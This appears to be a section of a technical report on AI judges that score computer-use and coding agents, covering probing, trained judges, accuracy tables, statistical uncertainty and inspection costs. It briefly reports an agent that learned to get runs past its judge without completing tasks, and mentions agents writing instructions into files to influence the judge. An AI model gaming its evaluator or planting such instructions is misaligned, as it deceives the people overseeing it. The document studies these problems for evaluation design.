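If p is the judge's chance of a correct verdict without probing and q is its chance after probing, probing is worthwhile when q > 1.7p − 0.4. At p = 0.7, the probe must raise the chance of a correct verdict above 0.79. When p exceeds about 0.82, even a perfect probe isn't worthwhile. When p is below about 0.57, probing is worthwhile even if it reveals nothing, because the penalty for a wrong verdict is smaller after a probe.

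Learning when to stop matters because models often don't stop on their own. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters that search for evidence to answer questions. Even after judging five results in a row useless, the agents switched from searching to answering on at most 3% of questions. Their success rate rose when the software enforced a stopping rule.

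Wang and colleagues compared prompted and trained judges on 414 runs from OSWorld, 100 from MobileWorld (phone tasks) and 100 from WebArena-Verified (web tasks). Each figure is the percentage of a judge's verdicts that agreed with the benchmark's own checker. Arrows show the change from prompting to training.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
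| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.9 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| 4-billion-parameter Qwen | 73.7 → 82.0 | 73.5 → 77.5 | 61.5 → 62.8 | 69.6 → 74.1 |
| 2-billion-parameter Qwen | 66.5 → 77.8 | 65.0 → 72.5 | 55.0 → 62.0 | 62.2 → 70.8 |
| 1-billion-parameter MiniCPM | 52.3 → 77.1 | 58.8 → 75.5 | 40.5 → 62.3 | 50.5 → 71.6 |

On OSWorld, training brought the 4-billion-parameter judge level with GPT-5.4. Its higher average comes mostly from the phone tasks, where GPT-5.4 did poorly. The judge had no training on the phone and web benchmarks. After training, it judged about four more runs in every hundred correctly on the phone benchmark and about one more on the web benchmark. The smallest model gained much more, but an undecided verdict counts as an error, so some of that gain may come from learning to give a verdict at all. The researchers don't report balanced accuracy.

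For the 4-billion-parameter judge on OSWorld, imitation raised agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and practice added another 2.6 points. Without probing, the fully trained judge reached only 74.1%, almost the same as the prompted judge with probing. The full gain therefore required both probing and training.

Training mainly improved the judge's choice of checks. The comparison used 33 runs in which the recording lacked the deciding evidence but the interface could still reveal it. When the trained judge wrote the checks, about 62% of the probe's actions looked for relevant evidence, compared with 48% when GPT-5.4 wrote them. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16% to 5.5%.

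In one case, the task was to disable Presenter Console, a display feature in presentation software. When a check named only the setting, the probe searched for nine steps without finding it. The trained judge also gave the menu path, and the probe found the setting in two steps.

Another task required notes on every slide. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge had the probe look for one slide without notes. Finding one was enough to prove failure, but confirming success would still have required checking every slide.

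The researchers then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter agent. Before this training, the agent solved 43.9% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts. This rose to 45.7% with the prompted judge's rewards and 47.1% with the trained judge's, a difference of only four tasks between the judges. The trained judge tried to probe in only 4.3% of cases during the training, so nearly all its rewards came from reading the recording.

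### Finding the screenshot before reading it

When the environment no longer exists, training can still teach a judge to search the recording. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into finding the screenshot that contains the deciding evidence and reading the relevant detail in it.

The first experiment tested whether extra screenshots interfere with a judge's reading of the relevant one. It used 123 runs that a judge could decide from one screenshot, which was always included in the input. As other screenshots from the same run were added, the F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter judge fell from 68% to 61%, and its precision fell from 56% to 45%. Adding images of random noise did not cause this drop, so it came from the competing content rather than the length of the input. Giving a small model the whole recording can therefore make it more lenient, even though Qwen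 3.6 27B did best with the whole recording in *AgentHorizon*.

SeekJudge uses one 9-billion-parameter model in four roles:

1. For each step, one role compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines.
2. Another identifies the button or field that the agent clicked.
3. A third reads the resulting text timeline. If it lacks evidence, it chooses a screenshot and asks a specific question about it.
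4. The fourth sees only that question and screenshot, and returns a short answer.

The exchange between the last two can continue for eight rounds. The researchers trained the model on larger models' judgments of about 11,000 runs, then tested it on CUAStepBench, a new set of 278 runs whose outcomes the larger models had found hard to determine.

CUAJudge, the main comparison, reads many screenshots in one request. Balanced accuracy in the table is approximate because it is calculated from the published scores and the counts inferred from them (145 successes and 133 failures).

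| Judge | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 80% |
| SeekJudge | Trained 9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2% | 70% |
| SeekJudge | Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.6% | 96.4% | 71.3% | 58% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5 mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 71% |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.0% | 62.1% | 66.7% | 68% |

When both run on GPT-5 mini, SeekJudge has a higher F1 than CUAJudge but no higher balanced accuracy, because it is more lenient. A judge that passed every run here would get an F1 of about 69%. SeekJudge with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored only slightly more and passed about 80% of the failed runs, so splitting the work into roles didn't make that model a good judge.

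The web runs in *AgentRewardBench* give stronger evidence for the trained version. Its precision there was 74.2%, about the same as the 75.2% for CUAJudge on GPT-5 mini, but its recall was 79.2%, compared with 53.6% for CUAJudge.

In a test with larger models, asking about individual screenshots raised F1 by only 2.3 points over the text timeline alone. It helped more with identifying which steps were wrong, raising F1 by 7 points.

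SeekJudge also worked well as a source of training rewards. Across two small agents and three groups of OSWorld tasks, training on its rewards led to a success rate on new tasks 3.3 points higher than training on rewards from OSWorld's own checkers. When an 8-billion-parameter agent was trained on CUAJudge's rewards, the share of training runs that CUAJudge passed rose by 30 points, but the share that the checkers passed rose by only 5. The agent had apparently learned to get runs past CUAJudge without completing many more tasks. With SeekJudge's rewards, the increases were 14 and 9.5 points. The researchers had calibrated SeekJudge's scores on runs labelled by those same checkers, which may have helped.

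### Fixed checklists

A developer could avoid training by writing the checks in advance, so that the judge only has to carry them out. There is little evidence that this works. Wang and colleagues added two sample lists of checks to the prompts of larger judges, which raised GPT-5.4's average agreement by 0.6 points and lowered Kimi-K2.6's by 1.0. But the samples came from unrelated tasks and only showed what a good list looks like, so the experiment didn't test a checklist written for the task itself.

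A result from the same paper suggests that such a checklist might work. When the trained judge wrote the checks, a 4-billion-parameter probe did as well as one with 35 billion parameters (82.1% and 82.0% agreement on OSWorld). Small models can apparently carry out well-specified checks, so a stronger model or a person could write the list once per task and a small model could apply it to every run.

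Each item on the list should specify what to check, where to find it, and what result would count as a failure. For Presenter Console, that means the name of the setting, the menu path and the value that would show it was still on. The author should write the list from the instruction and the initial state before seeing the agent's work. In the VoteNet case, a list based on the agent's edit would probably have repeated the judge's mistake.

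A judge using a fixed list can still fail a good run if the agent saved the right result somewhere unexpected, so the judge needs permission to search further when an expected file is missing. It also still needs to compare the state before and after the run to check for side effects.

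## Calculating how much of the gap access closes

Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 in *AJ-Bench* by 1.8 points on databases and by 31 on PowerPoint. A developer choosing between adding tools and paying for a stronger model needs to compare these gains with the stronger model's lead over the weaker one.

Let W and S be the scores of the weaker and the stronger judge when both read only the transcript, and let W′ and S′ be their scores with access. Then

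share of the gap closed = (W′ − W) / (S − W)

If the weaker judge scores 60, the stronger one scores 80, and access raises the weaker judge's score to 75, then access has closed 15 of the 20 points between them, or 75% of the gap. At 100%, the weaker judge matches the stronger one, and above 100% it scores higher.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined a similar measure for a training problem. They trained a strong model on labels written by a weak one, then measured how far it rose above the weak model's own score:

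performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. For judges, the upper end of the gap, S, is much lower because the stronger judge reads the same incomplete transcript as the weaker one, so we should expect shares above 100%.

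### The share in AJ-Bench

When judging from transcripts, GPT-5 mini scored 16.05 points below Gemini 3 Pro, the best transcript reader. Tools raised its score by 13.41 points, or 84% of that gap. DeepSeek was 10.56 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and gained 12.85 points with tools, or 122% of its gap.

Both figures depend on how the categories are combined:

| Scores included | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek |
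|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, equal weight | 84% | 122% |
| Seven categories, weighted by runs | 67% | 105% |
| Files and PostgreSQL only, weighted by runs | 40% | 83% |

The last row is the relevant one for someone who mostly judges file and database work. The shares for single categories vary much more, from 23% (databases) to 177% (Excel) for GPT-5 mini and from 80% (files) to 374% (Word) for DeepSeek. Averaging DeepSeek's seven shares gives 160% instead of 122%, because the categories with tiny gaps dominate the average. It's better to average the scores first and divide once.

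The choice of stronger judge matters even more. GPT-5 mini's gain is 13.41 points in every row here:

| Stronger judge, reading transcripts | Lead over GPT-5 mini | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | 125% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8 | 172% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 664% |
| GPT-5.1 | −5.5 | −244% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are more capable than GPT-5 mini, but they did poorly at judging from transcripts in this test. The share has no useful meaning when the supposedly stronger judge scores lower. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) gives the same warning about the original measure. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies mainly on plain accuracy because differences in the ratio between weak models were not informative. Anyone who publishes a share should print the three scores beside it.

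A very large share can also mean that the transcript lacked the evidence both judges needed. In the invoice example, no transcript reader could exceed 94% accuracy. If the weaker judge scored 90% from the transcript, the stronger one scored 93%, and database access raised the weaker one to 98%, the share would be 267%, largely because the stronger judge also lacked the evidence.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a real case of this. The judge was stronger than the agent and received the full text of the files, the changes, and its own past verdicts, but not the measured effect of each change. It rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It also accepted a tidy redesign of a web page that lowered the conversion rate, the share of visitors who take the desired action. The judge could calculate the page's length but not how that length affected visitors.

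### Giving the stronger judge the same tools

The formula compares a weaker judge that has access with a stronger judge that doesn't. In practice, a developer who has built the tools can usually give them to either model. *AgentHorizon* has all four scores, although its tools search recordings and don't reach the environment. These are balanced accuracies on the hard items:

| | Whole recording in the prompt | Record tools | Gain |
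|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5's lead | 2.1 | 11.7 | 9.6 |

Without tools, GPT-5.4 mini scored 2.1 points below GPT-5.5. Tools raised its score by 2.7 points, putting it above GPT-5.5 without tools, so the share of the gap closed is 2.7 / 2.1, or 129%. But GPT-5.5 gained more from tools than GPT-5.4 mini did, so its lead grew to 11.7 points when both had them.

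The 129% is relevant to a developer choosing between building tools for a small model and sending whole recordings to a large one. The 11.7 points matter once the tools exist and the only choice left is the model. A share for that second decision uses the stronger judge's score with tools:

(W′ − W) / (S′ − W) = 2.7 / 14.4 = 19%

On the simpler items, GPT-5.4 mini was already ahead without tools, and tools made it worse. The original formula still gives (91.2 − 94.0) / (84.4 − 94.0), or 29%, which looks like modest progress.

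Access can also narrow the stronger judge's lead. In *AJ-Bench*, Gemini 3 Flash read transcripts better than GPT-5 mini. Shi and colleagues tested both with tools in three categories, and Gemini's lead shrank in each: from 8.3 to 7.0 points on wide search, from 16.1 to 11.1 on files, and from 33.2 to 14.2 on PowerPoint. One plausible explanation is that GPT-5 mini had been missing basic evidence that the tools made easy to find, while the *AgentHorizon* judges already had the whole recording and gained only if they searched it well.

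### The same judge on two Gemini models

Sun and colleagues tested whether a stronger model helps when the evidence stays the same. They ran three judges on Gemini 3 Flash and again on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test set, OSReward-Hard, has 284 difficult recordings with human labels. No judge had access to the environment.

| Judge | Accuracy, Flash | Accuracy, Pro | Balanced accuracy, Flash | Balanced accuracy, Pro |
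|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge (checklist) | 63.4% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| OS-Themis (milestones) | 65.7% | 66.1% | 63.2% | 61.1% |
| VeriCUA | 70.4% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

Only VeriCUA improved on both measures with the stronger model, and its gain was small, at about eight recordings and less than one point of balanced accuracy. VeriCUA on Flash was also 7.7 points more accurate than the checklist judge on Pro, so how a judge searched the recording mattered more than which of these two models it used.

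The researchers also ran a simpler judge, which makes a single model call, on several models. This allows a comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8:

| | Single call, Flash | VeriCUA, Flash | Single call, Opus 4.8 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set, accuracy | 57.0% | 70.4% | 69.7% | 106% |
| Hard set, balanced accuracy | 65.2% | 68.3% | 69.7% | 69% |
| Full set, accuracy | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.7% | 7% |
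| Full set, balanced accuracy | 88.2% | 86.3% | 90.0% | −106% |

The full set has 1,019 recordings, including the hard ones. VeriCUA closed the accuracy gap on the hard set but almost none of it on the full set, where its balanced accuracy was lower than the single call's. A developer should calculate the share of the gap closed on the mix of runs the judge will evaluate.

### How uncertain the share is

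The Word category in *AJ-Bench* has 24 runs, 12 successes and 12 failures. If a judge passes a fraction r of n₁ successes and rejects a fraction s of n₀ failures, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

½ √( r(1 − r)/n₁ + s(1 − s)/n₀ )

With 24 runs, GPT-5 mini's score of 53% from transcripts has a standard error of 10 points and a 95% interval from about 33% to 73%. Its score of 72% with tools has a standard error of about 9 points. The gain is 19 points, with a 95% margin of error of 27 points if the two scores are independent. Judging the same runs both times probably reduces that uncertainty, but the runs come from only 12 tasks, which may increase it.

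F1 is just as fragile. A judge that passes 9 of the 12 successes and 5 of the 12 failures has an F1 of 69.2%. Passing one more success raises it to 74.1%. DeepSeek was only 2.4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on Word, so one changed verdict could have reversed the gap used to calculate the 374% share.

The division makes these errors worse when the lead is small. Suppose W, W′ and S are independent and each has a standard error σ. For a lead L = S − W and a share R, the standard error of the share is approximately

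(σ / L) √(2 − 2R + 2R²)

With σ = 2 points, and access that really closes half of the gap, the results look like this:

| Stronger judge's lead | Gain from access | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 8 points | 20% to 80% |
| 8 points | 4 points | −10% to 110% |
| 4 points | 2 points | −70% to 170% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the approximation fails when the lead could plausibly be zero. This is the case in *AgentHorizon*, where each score on the hard items has a standard error of about 2 points. GPT-5.5's lead without tools is 2.1 points, with an interval from about −3 to 7, so the 129% carries almost no information. Its lead with tools is 11.7 points, with an interval from about 6 to 17. The increase of 9.6 points is less certain, with an interval from about 2 to 17. These intervals don't account for the harness, and moving only GPT-5.5 from Codex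 to OpenCode would reduce its lead with tools to 8 points.

Sun and colleagues' live tests on AndroidWorld have the same problem. The screenshot judge was right on 58 of 74 runs with Flash and 59 with Pro, while VeriCUA on Flash was right on 67. The share is 9 / 1, or 900%, and one more error by the Pro judge would have made it undefined.

Comparing scores directly avoids the division. Access closed at least half of the gap if W′ is at or above the midpoint of W and S, and all of it if W′ is at or above S.

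### When the agent gets stronger

The gap between a weaker and a stronger judge, measured on the same runs, can stay the same while both judges become less accurate as agents improve. If a new agent lowers the weaker judge's accuracy from 75% to 65% and the stronger judge's from 85% to 75%, the gap is still 10 points.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this for coding agents. The main test used 35 published agents, built from different models and versions of the same simple software, on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three judges, running on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, read the bug report and the patch. Li compared patches for the same task that had the same test result, so that stronger agents' success on harder tasks wouldn't distort the comparison.

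The judges accepted more failed patches when the agent was stronger. In a follow-up on the same 250 tasks, with eight versions of the OpenHands agent, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and false acceptance averaged 0.944 over the three judges. Since no correlation can exceed 1, each judge's correlation was at least 0.83. The judges' ability to separate good patches from bad ones fell as agents improved, with an average correlation of −0.937.

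*Variation in Verification* (2025) offers a likely reason from tests on reasoning problems. Weak models make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and stronger models make fewer of them. As the models improved, the judges caught fewer wrong answers, though their recognition of correct answers changed much less. Faulty labels are another possible cause of the coding results, because stronger agents may write more valid patches that the tests wrongly reject, and a judge is right to pass those patches. Independent human review of Li's patches is still pending.

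A change in false acceptance can distort a comparison between two versions of an agent. Suppose the old version solves 50% of tasks and the new one 60%. The judge passes 90% of successes from both, but it passes 20% of the old version's failures and 30% of the new one's:

- Old version: 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55% passed
- New version: 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 66% passed

The judge reports an 11-point improvement, close to the true 10, only because two errors nearly cancel. If its error rates had been the same for both versions, it would have reported 7 points. If the new version had solved only 50%, like the old one, the judge would have reported a 5-point improvement when there was none.

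Correcting the new score with the old version's error rates can increase the error. In Li's data, it raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In the example, the correction gives (66 − 20) / 0.7, or 65.7%, when the truth is 60%. A developer therefore needs labelled runs from the current agent to know how accurate the judge is now.

Li's coding judges ran no tests and opened no other files, so the experiment doesn't show whether access would prevent the decline. Few results vary both access and agent strength. The closest are from Cui and colleagues' comparison on OSWorld. A judge that saw only the final screenshot was 6 points less accurate on runs by Claude than on runs by the much weaker UI-TARS. For VAGEN, which could also operate the machine, the difference was half a point. The smaller difference is encouraging, but these are plain accuracies,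 not adjusted for the two agents' very different success rates. The judges also ran on the same model as the stronger agent.

VeriCUA's results on recorded web tasks show no steady decline. Running on Gemini 3 Flash, VeriCUA had a balanced accuracy of 83.9% on runs by that same model, 85.3% on runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.3% on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. With about 240 runs per agent, these differences could partly be due to chance.

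There is even less evidence on whether a judge must be able to do the task itself, and the nearest results are from mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would judge the same share correctly as it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models beat the low standard of blanket approval. It also doesn't test whether a weaker model can check a stronger one's work.

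### An experiment to separate the effects

A better experiment would vary the judge's strength, its access and the agent's strength together:

1. **Agents.** Choose three agents with clearly different success rates and run them in the same harness. Let each attempt every task several times, and save a snapshot and a full transcript of every run.
2. **Runs.** Find 300 tasks on which every agent has at least one success and one failure. Pick one of each at random per agent, which gives 1,800 runs.
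3. **Labels.** Have two people label the candidate runs from the transcript and the final state, without seeing the agent's name or any judge's verdict.
4. **Judges.** Use one model weaker than all three agents and one at least as capable as the best of them.
5. **Access.** Give each judge the whole transcript, then the transcript with record tools, then the same with read-only tools on a restored snapshot. Keep the harness and the judging instructions the same.
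6. **Ability to solve.** Let both judge models attempt every task four times as agents, so that the results can be split by whether the judge could do the work.

This produces 10,800 verdicts. The main results are the balanced accuracies W, W′, S and S′ for each agent. The experimenters should decide which comparisons to make before reading any verdicts. To calculate the intervals, they should resample whole tasks, as Li does, because runs of the same task aren't independent.

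If the judges are right about 75% of the time on both successes and failures, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. One judge's lead over the other is then uncertain by about 5 points either way, and the change in that lead when both get access is uncertain by about 7. The actual intervals may be narrower because the judges see identical runs. The design could detect a change as large as the one in *AgentHorizon*, but not a change of 2 or 3 points.

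Using the same tasks for every agent keeps task difficulty from being mistaken for agent strength. But it excludes tasks the weakest agent never solves, and a weaker judge may have the most trouble with those. A second set of tasks that only the strongest agent can solve would cover them, with its results reported separately.

If missing evidence is the main problem, W′ should stay close to S′ and hold steady as the agents improve, even on tasks the weaker judge can't solve. If the weaker judge can't choose or interpret the checks, S′ − W′ should grow as the agents improve, mostly because of the tasks that judge can't solve. Both judges could also lose accuracy together despite full access, and replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one wouldn't restore it.

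## What inspection costs and when to pay for it

Inspection is worth paying for when the errors it prevents would cost more than the inspection. Model tokens are the easiest cost to measure. A developer may also have to pay for machines, for tools to read each application's data, and for any damage a judge causes when it has access to live systems.

### The price of searching a recording

Lù and colleagues measured what each judge used when it searched the *AgentHorizon* recordings with tools. The figures are averages per recording.

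| Judge | Input tokens | Tool calls | Screenshots opened | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 554,000 | 9.2 | 7.8 | $0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,393,000 | 24.2 | 30.2 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 514,000 | 18.6 | 11.9 | $0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 452,000 | 10.6 | 8.3 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 324,000 | 20.0 | 8.4 | $0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1,041,000 | 8.1 | 3.6 | $0.09 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 243,000 | 8.1 | 6.0 | $0 |
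| Gemma 4 31B | 102,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | $0 |

At these rates, judging all 1,373 items costs about $554 with GPT-5.5 and $146 with GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Opus 4.7 costs 63% more than GPT-5.5, although it was less accurate on the hard items.

The Qwen and Gemma judges appear free because the researchers hosted them on H100 GPUs and counted only charges from outside providers. To estimate the hardware cost per verdict, a developer can divide the hourly price of the hardware by the number of verdicts produced per hour. At an assumed $3 an hour and 40 verdicts an hour, each verdict costs 7.5 cents, not far below the cost with GPT-5.4 mini.

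A judge that opens only a few screenshots can still be expensive. GPT-5.5 opened 12 on average but used 514,000 input tokens, probably because each tool call resends the whole conversation to the model.

### The price of reading everything at once

Lù and colleagues give no prices for their direct judges, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, priced a similar method on 305 long desktop tasks. Their judge receives every step of a run, with its screenshot, in one request that averages about 145,000 input tokens. It decides which sub-goal each step served and whether the step completed it. They used three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The prices below are the paper's totals divided by the 305 tasks.

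| Model | Reasoning effort | Price per run | Sub-goals judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol (largest) | Maximum | $0.82 | 94.1% |
| Sol | None | $0.62 | 83.8% |
| Terra | Maximum | $0.51 | 93.9% |
| Terra | None | $0.31 | 91.5% |
| Luna (smallest) | Maximum | $0.05 | 91.2% |
| Luna | None | $0.03 | 84.3% |

Human reviewers scored 95.6% on the same measure. A judge that always answered "complete" would score about 65%, because that share of the sub-goals was complete. At maximum effort, Sol scored 2.9 points higher than Luna but cost 16 times as much.

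These runs average 55 steps, with about 2,600 input tokens per step. At that rate, a 121-step recording, the median length in *AgentHorizon*, would need about 317,000 tokens in one request, fewer than GPT-5.5 used to search such recordings with tools. But GPT-5.5's search cost 40 cents a run, while even the cheapest version of Sol cost 62 cents for shorter runs, so token counts alone are a poor guide to cost. One likely reason for the difference is that providers often charge less for text repeated from an earlier request, which saves money for a judge that makes many calls. The *OSWorld-Pro* prices include no such discount.

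Short text transcripts take far less compute to read. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful behaviour from a model's internal activity, also measured ordinary judges for comparison. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a judge used about 1,200 tokens per run when it read only the final answer and 5,500 when it read the full transcript. Judge calls took about 1 to 3 seconds on average.

### Reading and inspecting with the same model

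Sun and colleagues' cost figures for VeriCUA come closer to a like-for-like comparison, because all the judges below ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Judge | Evidence | Tokens per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three transcript-reading judges, combined total | Recordings | 33,000–35,000 | Not reported |
| VeriCUA | The same set of recordings | 345,000–378,000 | Not reported |
| Generated checker | Live phone | 16,200 | 60 seconds |
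| VeriCUA | Live phone | 39,200 | 97 seconds |

The three transcript-reading judges made four model calls in total, averaging about 8,500 tokens per call. VeriCUA used roughly 40 times as many when it searched a recording, but fewer than five times as many when it inspected a live phone. The phone tasks were different, so that comparison is only approximate. Still, a judge searching a recording has to go through many images to find a fact that takes a few words in a database row.

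Inspection can even cost about the same as reading, as it did in Zhuge and colleagues' original test.

### Spending the same budget in different ways

If inspection costs more, a developer could instead spend the extra money on rereading the transcript. Sun and colleagues tested this on recordings by giving three judges roughly matched budgets. A judge that normally makes one call could make ten, the checklist judge (CUAJudge) had a fixed step limit, and VeriCUA had an exploration limit. Arrows show accuracy at the default and matched budgets.

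| Judge | All recordings | Hard recordings |
|---|---|---|
| One call → ten calls | 82.2% → 83.5% | 57.4% → 58.5% |
| CUAJudge | 83.7% → 84.8% | 63.4% → 64.5% |
| VeriCUA | 87.2% → 86.4% | 70.4% → 68.7% |

Making ten calls instead of one raised the score by only about a point. VeriCUA lost a little accuracy under its tighter limit but stayed ahead. The comparison is rough because the limits use different units. No judge had access to the final state.

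Money can be better spent on a new kind of evidence than on repeating the same check. On recorded web tasks, adding interface trees to the screenshots raised VeriCUA's token use by 8%, from 234,000 to 252,000. Its accuracy stayed at 80.0%, but the share of runs it settled from the evidence rose from 33% to 75%, so it relied much less on its initial judgment. With the trees alone, it used 178,000 tokens and scored 76.7%.

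In the live phone tests, too, combining three identical passes raised agreement with the labels by only 1.8 points over the best single pass. Adding an extra pass that could view images raised it another 6.1 points. Each pass uses about 43,000 to 51,000 tokens.

### Machines, engineering and risk

Restoring a phone snapshot takes about 15 seconds and one VeriCUA pass takes about 100, so 1,000 verdicts take 32 hours on one emulator or 38 minutes on fifty. Assuming an emulator costs 20 cents an hour, machine time adds less than a cent to each verdict. The delay matters more in reinforcement learning, where an update may have to wait for the slowest verdict.

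Engineering the tools that connect a judge to an application is a fixed cost, so the cost per verdict falls as the developer uses them more. If the work costs $5,000, it adds $5 per verdict over 1,000 verdicts, or half a cent over a million. Web access also has running costs. In *AJ-Bench*, for example, the judge's own model summarises the long pages it opens, which adds model calls.

Some runs can't be replayed because a website has changed or an email has already gone out. Shi and colleagues excluded unstable and highly time-sensitive tasks, so their results don't include the cost of handling such runs. A developer who hasn't filtered out such tasks has to judge these runs from the transcript, send them to a person or leave them undecided.

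A judge with write access or live credentials could also delete files, send messages or spend money. Even VeriCUA's read-only commands run through software with root access, which gives it full control of the emulated phone. Root access is acceptable on a disposable emulator but much riskier on a company's working systems. The agent may also have written text in the files a judge opens, including instructions meant to influence the judge.

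Even a small chance of serious damage can add more to the cost of an inspection than the tokens do. If one inspection in 10,000 causes $1,000 of damage, the expected cost is 10 cents per inspection, about as much as GPT-5.4 mini's tokens. Inspecting a copy of the data through a read-only account removes most of this risk.

### The break-even rule

The value of inspection depends on how it changes both kinds of error. Let

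- f be the share of runs that failed
- α and α′ be the false acceptance rates without and with inspection
- β and β′ be the false rejection rates without and with inspection
- L_A and L_R be the losses from one false acceptance and one false rejection
- ΔC be the extra cost of inspection per run, including a share of the engineering.

On average, each run that the judge inspects saves f(α − α′)L_A through fewer false acceptances and (1 − f)(β − β′)L_R through fewer false rejections. Inspection is worthwhile if

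ΔC < f(α − α′)L_A + (1 − f)(β − β′)L_R

If inspection makes one kind of error more common, that term is negative.

The hard items in *AgentHorizon* provide real error rates for an example. With tools, GPT-5.4 mini's false acceptance rate fell from 52.8% to 28.9%, but its false rejection rate rose from 14.1% to 32.6%. If half of the runs fail, the right-hand side is

0.5 × 0.239 × L_A − 0.5 × 0.185 × L_R

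The judge with tools costs 10.7 cents, so using it adds at most that much. If a false rejection costs $1, tools are worthwhile once a false acceptance costs more than about $1.67.

The table shows the expected loss per run for four judges under three assumptions about losses, calculated with the same method. Only the rows with tools include the judge's price, because the prices for the direct rows are unknown.

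| Judge | Both errors cost $1 | False acceptance $5, false rejection $1 | False acceptance $1, false rejection $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, direct | $0.33 | $1.39 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.5, direct | $0.31 | $0.70 | $1.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, tools | $0.41 | $0.99 | $1.07 |
| GPT-5.5, tools | $0.59 | $0.79 | $1.16 |

When false acceptances are expensive, GPT-5.5 with tools is better value than GPT-5.4 mini with tools, despite costing almost four times as much. GPT-5.5 reading the recording directly is better still if each call costs less than about 9 cents. When false rejections are expensive, GPT-5.4 mini should read the recording directly unless each call costs more than about 45 cents. Developers should replace these error rates with rates from their own runs, since judges make fewer mistakes on an ordinary mix of items than on the hard ones.

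### Deciding whether to inspect one run

The same reasoning applies to a single run. Suppose the transcript gives the run a probability p of having succeeded. Passing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)L_A, and failing it has an expected loss of pL_R. A judge without further evidence should choose the smaller loss. An inspection that always gives the right answer removes that loss, so it is worthwhile if

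ΔC < min((1 − p)L_A, pL_R)

Suppose a false acceptance costs $5, a false rejection costs $1 and an inspection costs 12 cents. Inspection is then worthwhile when p is between 12% and 97.6%. If a false acceptance costs $1,000, as it might with a payment, the upper limit rises to 99.988%, so the judge should inspect almost every run it would otherwise pass.

In the invoice example, the judge couldn't tell 240 successes from 60 failures by reading the transcripts. Passing all 300 runs would cost $300 and failing them all would cost $240, so without inspection it's cheaper to fail them. Querying the database for all 300 costs $36, which saves $204 compared with failing them. If the database tool costs $5,000 to build, it pays for itself after about 24,500 invoice runs, including the 70% that need no query.

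### Reading first and inspecting some runs

Inspecting only the runs that need it keeps most of the benefit at a lower average cost. A staged judge can work as follows:

1. A cheap judge reads every transcript and estimates the probability of success.
2. An inspecting judge checks runs in the uncertain range, runs with high stakes, and runs with a requirement the transcript can't settle.
3. The inspecting judge reuses its checkers when several runs attempt the same task.
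4. The inspecting judge also checks a random sample of the remaining runs.

Let c_r be the cost of reading a run and c_i the cost of inspecting one. If the system sends a share s of runs to inspection and audits a share a of the rest, the average cost per run is

C = c_r + [s + (1 − s)a]c_i

Suppose reading costs 3 cents, about the price of Luna without reasoning, and inspection costs 12 cents, about the price of GPT-5.4 mini with tools plus a cent for the machine. If the judge inspects the 300 ambiguous invoice runs and audits 5% of the other 700, the average cost is

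0.03 + (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) × 0.12 = $0.070

That is $70 for 1,000 runs, compared with $120 for inspecting all of them without a first reading. If we ignore the cost of the audit, staging is cheaper when s < 1 − c_r/c_i, which is 75% in this example.

Reusing checkers lowers c_i. Writing them takes about half of VeriCUA's 100 seconds, so using one set for eight attempts at the same task would cut the average time per attempt to about 56 seconds. This works only if the application stores its data the same way each time.

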